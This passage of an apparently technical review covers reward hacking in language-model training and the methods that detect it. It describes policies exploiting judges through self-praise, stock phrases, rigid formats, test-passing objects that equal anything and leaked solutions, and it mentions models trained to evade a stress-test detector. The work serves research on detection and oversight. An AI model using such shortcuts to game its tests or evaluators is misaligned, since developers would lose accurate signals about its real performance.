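The verifier accepts a growing share of the model's outputs throughout the run because they keep getting closer to the verifier's center. The true error falls until about round 4 and then rises. From that point, the run meets the definition of exploitation, although the verifier has not changed and the model has not learned a new way to exploit it.

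In the limit, the remaining error equals the verifier's bias, so an unbiased verifier leads to the truth. A mildly biased one can still improve the model, as it does here, where the error falls from 4 to 1. If the model had started with an error of 0.5, the same verifier would have made it worse.

Yi and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations, then tested it on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images and retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its outputs that a verifier scored as most realistic. On FID, a measure of distance from real images where lower is better, the best retrained generator scored 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. But the verifier had been trained on those 60,000 images, so its selections gave the generator information it lacked. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed.

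In one study, researchers fine-tuned a small language model to summarize news. In each round, they retrained it on the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Its test score rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while a run without filtering made no clear progress. The test used the same word-overlap score as the filter, so the experiment can't show whether the summaries improved in other ways.

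The theory requires an outside verifier. If the model instead filtered its outputs using its own current estimate as the center, the accepted points would be spread evenly around that estimate, so the next model's estimate would be the same on average. A self-judge can help only if it can recognize something that the model doesn't reliably produce, a difference called the generation–verification gap. Even then, any bias in the self-judge can shift as the model changes, so the loop may have no fixed point to converge to.

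### When a perfect verifier doesn't help

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, removed the verifier's bias. Their verifier compares each answer with the true value and accepts it if the error is at most $\delta$. Even with this verifier, stricter checking doesn't always produce a better model.

The outcome depends on how $\delta$ compares with two other quantities. One is the starting model's typical error, which is about $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ coefficients and $n$ real data points. The other is the random noise $\tau$ in the generated answers, which plays the role of sampling temperature. If the noise is larger than the starting model's error, and training updates all the coefficients, the squared error inherited from the starting model falls to roughly

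$$\frac{d}{n}\,\min\!\big(1,\,(\delta/\tau)^4\big)$$

Once the tolerance is below the noise, halving it cuts the inherited error to about a sixteenth, provided that enough answers still pass.

But if the noise is smaller than the tolerance, and both are smaller than the starting model's error, the inherited error stays near $d/n$ no matter how strict the check is. The model's answers barely vary, so the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions that the model already gets right. To learn to correct a mistake, the model needs some answers that land near the truth by chance. Too much noise also hurts, because fewer answers pass the check and training on them gives less precise estimates. Sheen and Zhou found the lowest error at an intermediate noise level.

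A strict check can also increase the error when training updates only some of the coefficients, as many compute-saving fine-tuning methods do. The frozen coefficients keep their original errors, which add noise to the estimates of the others, and a strict check leaves fewer answers to average that noise out. When the generation noise is large, the error is therefore lowest at a moderate tolerance. In a simulation with 2,000 real data points and 10 of 20 coefficients frozen, the theoretical optimum is roughly 0.07.

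Sheen and Zhou show that when every coefficient is updated in repeated rounds, the initial error shrinks exponentially if the check is strict enough relative to the noise. This agrees with the unbiased case in Yi and colleagues' analysis. A loop with an exact checker can therefore stall because its samples vary too little, so a stall alone is not evidence of a flawed judge.

### Telling collapse from exploitation

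The theories suggest different symptoms for collapse without selection and for exploitation:

| | Collapse without selection | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | No reason to rise | Rises |
| Fit to real held-out data | Gets worse | May get worse or stay the same |
| Rare cases | Lost first | Lost if the judge disfavors them |
| Fluency | Eventually breaks down | Can stay high |
| More samples per round | Slow the decline | Don't correct the judge |

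Incoherent text alone doesn't show whether model collapse or proxy exploitation caused it. The model that answered "espionage" to a question about perfect squares was incoherent, but its consensus reward was near the maximum, so selection for that reward had caused the incoherence.

Accuracy on rare cases is the collapse measurement that carries over best to judged loops. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues built a test of this kind, in which each question gives a passage from the training text with a true continuation and a false one. The model passes if it gives the true one a higher probability. They argue that perplexity mostly reflects fluency and can miss lost facts. The test needs no judge, so developers could use it in a judged loop and score questions about rare facts separately. However, a model that can no longer write well may still rank given texts correctly, so the test can miss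 this kind of breakdown.

Perplexity on human-written text is harder to interpret in a judged loop than in unselected training. Unselected training aims to reproduce the original distribution, so a worse fit means failure, but a judged loop is meant to change the distribution. For example, a policy that learns to solve every problem by one reliable method will give a lower probability to human solutions that use other methods, even if its accuracy has improved.

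*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists several other warning signs, including lower entropy, fewer distinct n-grams and higher probabilities for the most common tokens. All three can also appear when training on correct answers is successful. The paper also lists an early loss of accuracy on rare cases, which is a more useful sign for the reasons above.

Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to score text generated by later models. Over the generations, most of the text became more probable under the first model, but a growing tail became extremely improbable. Developers can run the same check by plotting the probabilities that the starting model assigns to the policy's responses. An average such as KL divergence could hide this split, because the two changes partly offset each other.

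The clearest way to separate the two causes is a control run that repeats the loop with the same sampling settings, training and number of responses, but randomly chooses which responses to keep. If the control gets worse too, the cause is retraining on generated data, and if only the judged run gets worse, the cause is selection. This works best for loops that only fine-tune on the accepted responses, because DPO on random preferences can itself cause damage. The control also has to run long enough for collapse to appear. When Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues added new human text at every stage, they couldn't reliably observe collapse in fewer than six stages.

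## Can exploitation be detected without outside labels?

Human ratings, answer keys and hidden tests take time or money at every checkpoint. A detector that used only the loop's own output would need much less of both, but the usual candidates, KL divergence and output diversity, also change during ordinary learning. Newer detectors are more specific. Some analyze the training logs, while others compare the policy's probabilities under two prompts, alter responses to see what changes the judge's score, or question the model about its evaluator. Several track exploitation closely in the runs their designers studied, but each one needed outside labels, either to set it up or to check whether it worked.

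### Runs with a known onset

Testing a detector requires training runs in which someone knows when exploitation began. Partly for this purpose, Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, the setup in which they planted a 0.5 bonus in a judge's score. The bonus rewarded four features: particular words, warm or blessing phrases, self-praise and a rigid format. The prompts came from HealthBench and from VerInstruct, a dataset for instruction following.

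They date the onset by combining two measurements. One is the reward gap, the average difference between the scores with the bonus (biased) and without it (clean), over the $N_t$ responses at step $t$:

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\big(J_{\text{biased}}(i) - J_{\text{clean}}(i)\big)$$

With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means a fifth of the responses earn the bonus. The other measurement is the shortcut's prevalence, the percentage of high-scoring responses that contain it. Fixed text-matching rules determine prevalence, so it doesn't depend on the AI judge that awards the bonus. Wang and colleagues average both measurements over five steps and find the first step at which both reach a threshold. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they try 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and prevalences from 15% to 30%. They take the most common result as the onset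 and use the earliest and latest results as its range.

| Dataset and bias | Onset (range) | Odds ratio | Log-reading agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 75 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 454 |
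| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 482 |

The policy never exploited the tone bonus on VerInstruct or the format bonus on HealthBench.

The rule dates the spread of the shortcut, but quality may still be improving at that step because the rule doesn't require the clean score to have stopped rising. Five authors also labelled 120 responses from four of the runs without knowing which training step each came from. They agreed closely on how visible the shortcut was, so people can recognize these shortcuts reliably, but their agreement doesn't confirm the exact onsets.

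The odds ratio helps explain why some biases took seven times as long to emerge as others. It compares how often the shortcut appears in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. If 20% of successful responses and 10% of unsuccessful ones contain the shortcut, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. Rewarding good responses also spreads the shortcut when the ratio is above 1, but counteracts the bonus when the ratio is below 1, because the shortcut then tends to appear in worse responses.

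Within each dataset, runs with a higher odds ratio had an earlier onset. There are only three runs per dataset, and this pattern would appear in both datasets by chance about once in 36 times. The feature's initial rarity probably matters too, as in the two runs without exploitation.

Once the policy, Qwen3-4B, had found a bias, the shortcut usually spread quickly. With the format bias, however, prevalence took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. Even when prompted to use this format, the policy managed it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

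A run can show no sign of exploitation for 450 steps and then begin exploiting the proxy, so passing an early check doesn't rule it out later in training. The biases that emerge soonest are also the ones most often found in good responses, where they are probably hardest to recognize as shortcuts.

### An agent that reads the log

Wang and colleagues then gave an AI agent a copy of each training log with the clean scores and bonuses removed. The agent could see the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores. It compared early and late responses, guessed what had changed, wrote code to count it, and narrowed down the step at which the change started to spread.

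The best version located all six onsets with a total error of 120 steps. The format run accounted for 82 of those steps, but the shortcut spread so slowly in that run that the estimate still fell within the range. The other five estimates were each within 16 steps. A general-purpose coding agent using the same language model had a total error of 198 steps, so some of the accuracy came from the search procedure rather than the model.

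A simpler monitor examined three responses at each of 16 steps without comparing steps. It missed three of the six runs, even when it also saw the scores. One response that ends with "feel free to ask" is harmless, and the phrase becomes suspicious only when it goes from rare to appearing in nearly every response. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test, the simple monitor's estimates had a standard deviation of more than 160 steps, compared with about 8 for the agent, which cost roughly five cents per log.

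However, the agent had the whole log, including late responses full of the shortcut, while a developer watching a live run sees only the first few examples. Comparing only the two ends of a log doesn't work. An early version that did this placed the onset of the VerInstruct word bias at step 631 instead of 116.

The agent's explanations were less reliable than its estimates of when exploitation began. One version located the start of self-praise on HealthBench to within a single step but described the shortcut as a formatting template. A developer who trusted that description would have tried to fix the wrong bias.

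The comparison also covers only the six runs with exploitation, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The two runs in which the policy ignored the bonus could be used to estimate one. Detecting exploitation in all six runs is also limited evidence, because that result is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 39%.

The agent's success doesn't contradict the proof by Moya and colleagues, because the agent can use its language model's prior knowledge that self-praise and stock phrases are common ways to inflate a judge's score. The agent would have less evidence if the judge's error were subtler, such as giving full credit for a partly met criterion, because such an error leaves no telltale phrase to count.

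### Comparing the policy with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues, who used a panel of three frontier models to measure exploitation, also looked for a signal that needs no panel. Their self-internalization gap uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, they put a question's rubric into the prompt and sample ten responses. They then compute the average log-probability per token of each response twice, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it. The gap is the average difference over 300 questions:

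$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without}}(y) - \ell_{\text{with}}(y)\big], \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, \text{rubric})$$

Suppose the tokens in these responses have an average log-probability of −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, so the gap $\Delta$ is −0.3. If training raises the second figure to −0.6, the gap shrinks to −0.1. The quantity $-\Delta$ is roughly the per-token KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it, so $\Delta$ is normally negative. Unlike the usual KL measurement, it doesn't need the starting model, because it compares the current policy with itself.

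The gap between a policy's ordinary responses and those it writes with the rubric tracks learning because the rubric lets the policy target the criteria directly. The policy isn't given the rubric in training, so it has to learn to meet such criteria without it. As it does, its ordinary responses become more like the rubric-guided ones, and the gap closes. If the judge instead rewards responses that only appear to meet the criteria, the ordinary responses may stop getting closer to the rubric-guided ones or drift away from them.

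The correlation between the gap and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97 within each of the four main runs. With the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training and then levelled off or reversed. With the strong judge, it kept closing until the end. The gap always peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint and so provided no signal to stop early. The pattern was similar with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies.

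The peaks are better evidence than the correlations, because any two curves that rise steeply and then flatten will correlate strongly. But an error of 100 steps is large in a medical run of about 450 steps, and each setting had only one training run. Developers can also recognize a peak only after it has passed, so they would need to save earlier checkpoints.

The gap also can't be used to detect a bad rubric. It measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, and absorbing the rubric improves the policy only if the rubric rewards the right things. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing even though the panel, which judged without the rubric, preferred the starting model. On a seven-point scale, overall quality fell by about one point in that run and by 2.3 points in the run with the weak judge.

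### Changing the format and the content separately

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, alter a response and check whether the judge's score moves. For each response, they make five versions with the same meaning but a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. They make five more that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its key information. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ are the average drops in score from the two kinds of change, the test statistic is

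$$G(y) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}(y)}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}(y) + \Delta_{\text{cnt}}(y) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (This $G$ is unrelated to the reward gap above.) In their example of a real improvement, changing the format lowered the score by 0.08 and changing the content lowered it by 0.15, so $G$ is about 0.35. A value above 0.6 counts as exploitation.

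Akter and colleagues describe $G$ as ranging from 0 to 1, but the formula gives about 1.6 for their example of exploitation, where changing the format lowered the score by 0.31 and changing the content raised it by 0.12. The content versions must also pass an automatic check that they mean nearly the same as the original, so a judge that responded only to meaning would barely change its score for either kind of version, and $G$ would mostly reflect noise.

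To measure accuracy, Akter and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on four tasks with two judges, and three people labelled each of 1,200 response pairs. They report a precision of 74.2% (the share of alarms that are right) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of exploits caught). These figures are identical to those for one setting, summarization with GPT-4 as judge. Their detailed results give an overall precision of 71.7% and recall of 75.2%.

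These figures are for three detectors combined. One is the stress test, another tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and the third checks whether a response's reasoning supports its answer. Removing the stress test lowers the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 73.4% to 69.4%, the largest drop from removing any one detector.

By itself, the stress test caught 76% of exploits that depended on format. It caught only 11% to 18% of those that didn't, such as confident falsehoods, flattery and made-up citations. The correlation tracker caught 67% to 71% of these, but it needs human ratings.

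The claimed early warning also depends on human ratings, so it isn't a substitute for them, though it may be a good way to use them. Akter and colleagues report that the correlation tracker raised the alarm a median of three checkpoints before the human win rate fell below 50%. In the summarization run with GPT-4 as judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the tracker raised the alarm at the fourth.

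### Before the exploit appears

A model may be able to recognize which wrong answers its evaluator will accept before it starts exploiting that weakness. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) tested this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on programming problems. The training reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. A complete set of tests provided the gold reward.

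At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same solutions, including known exploits. They asked the model whether each solution solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might get past them. Two AI judges graded the answers from 0 to 5. The combined score is the share of exploits for which all three answers earned at least 4.

Of the three abilities, the model's assessments of correctness crossed the chosen threshold first, at about step 27, followed by its predictions of the test results at step 47 and its explanations of the exploits at step 103. The combined score reached 0.35 at step 124, and exploitation became sustained at step 164, when more than a quarter of the model's own solutions were exploits. This 40-step lead depends on the choice of 0.35, which Beigi and colleagues call descriptive. However, they report the same order for nearby thresholds.

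The combined score also gave information about later exploitation that the current exploitation rate did not. Checkpoints with a rate under 5% but a high score reached an average rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints that started at 15% to 30% but had a low score. Direct questions revealed more than the model's written reasoning did, since about a third of the explanations they elicited were missing from that reasoning.

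Beigi and colleagues found signs of the same abilities in the model's internal activations a few steps earlier. Removing the corresponding directions from the activations lowered the exploitation rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected ordinary coding accuracy, so these directions seem to help cause the exploitation. But the researchers derived them from the checkpoint at step 200, after exploitation was well under way, so no one could have used them as a warning during that run, though they might help in a later one.

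The score can also stay high when the model is rarely exploiting the tests. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched some copies of the model to the complete tests. Exploitation fell from 40% to 3%, but the combined score stayed near 0.73. When they switched back to the flawed tests after 80 steps, exploitation returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The high score was therefore a poor measure of the model's current behavior, but it did reflect how easily the model would relapse. A stronger model might also be able to explain these exploits from the start without using them, so each model would need its own baseline.

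The method can't detect an exploit that nobody has found yet, because someone has to supply examples of it, and the complete tests have to confirm that those examples fail.

### Audits in a large training run

These experiments mostly used small models and planted flaws. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes Xiaomi's audit of a much larger run. Xiaomi's bigger model has 1.02 trillion parameters and made about 25,000 attempts at tasks in each training step, mostly in coding. A common coding exploit was to look up the published solution. For example, when asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, the model installed a newer version and read the corrected code.

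Before training, Xiaomi had an agent search the task environments for leaked solutions and other weaknesses, fixed them, and repeated the search until the agent found no more. Another agent read four attempts at each coding task and compared its own verdicts with the test results. The tests may be too weak if they pass a solution the agent considers wrong, or too strict if they fail one it considers right.

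During training, Xiaomi regularly audited the logged attempts. For many coding tasks, an AI grader also compared attempts at the same problem and set the reward to zero when it found evidence that a solution relied on a leaked answer. The share of confirmed exploits stayed below 2% throughout.

Even 2% would be about 500 attempts per step, and the figure includes only exploits that the checks confirmed. It would be just as low if the policy had learned shortcuts that the checks missed. Removing the reward for confirmed exploits may encourage such shortcuts, because only undetected exploits would still earn reward. Once the grader affects the reward, it is part of the judge, so its count of exploits is no longer a held-out check.

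The audits are more reliable as a way to find weaknesses. Xiaomi used them to decide which leaks to close, and a few confirmed examples are enough for that, even if nobody knows how many others remain.

### False alarms and borrowed labels

Another problem with detectors that examine individual responses is that false alarms make up a larger share of their flags when exploitation is rarer. In the data from Akter and colleagues, people labelled 17.1% of cases as exploitation, and the combined detector wrongly flagged about 6.2% of the others. The table shows what the same recall and false-alarm rate would produce in 1,000 responses with different amounts of exploitation.

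| Share that are exploits | Exploits caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1% | 129 | 51 | 71% |
| 5% | 38 | 59 | 39% |
| 2% | 15 | 61 | 20% |

When exploitation is just starting, most alarms will therefore be false, so the total number of alarms is more useful than any single alarm. The total rises from 76 per 1,000 responses in the last row to 180 in the first, which is easy to notice. But this works only if the false-alarm rate stays steady as the policy changes. That rate was 3.2% in a separate test on real improvements, and it rose to 12.3% when Akter and colleagues trained models to evade the stress test.

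Setting the threshold usually takes labels too. Akter and colleagues chose the one that worked best on human-labelled examples. They also tried flagging any response above the 90th percentile of recent values of $G$, which needs no labels and worked almost as well. However, this rule would flag about a tenth of the responses even in a run with no exploitation.

We know how accurate these detectors are only because researchers checked them against outside labels. Wang and colleagues used the clean score, Mahmoud and colleagues used the panel, Akter and colleagues used human ratings, and Beigi and colleagues used the complete tests. A detector that works in one setting will work in another only if the judge makes similar mistakes there, and nobody can tell from the new training record whether it does.

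Developers can still use these detectors to reduce the number of labels they need. In a pilot run, they can plant a bias like the one they suspect and see how quickly the detector responds. A second run with a reliable reward, such as an answer key, shows how often the detector raises false alarms. In later runs, developers can use its alarms to help choose which checkpoints to send to human raters. They should also send some checkpoints chosen at random, because otherwise nobody would look at the exploits the detector misses.
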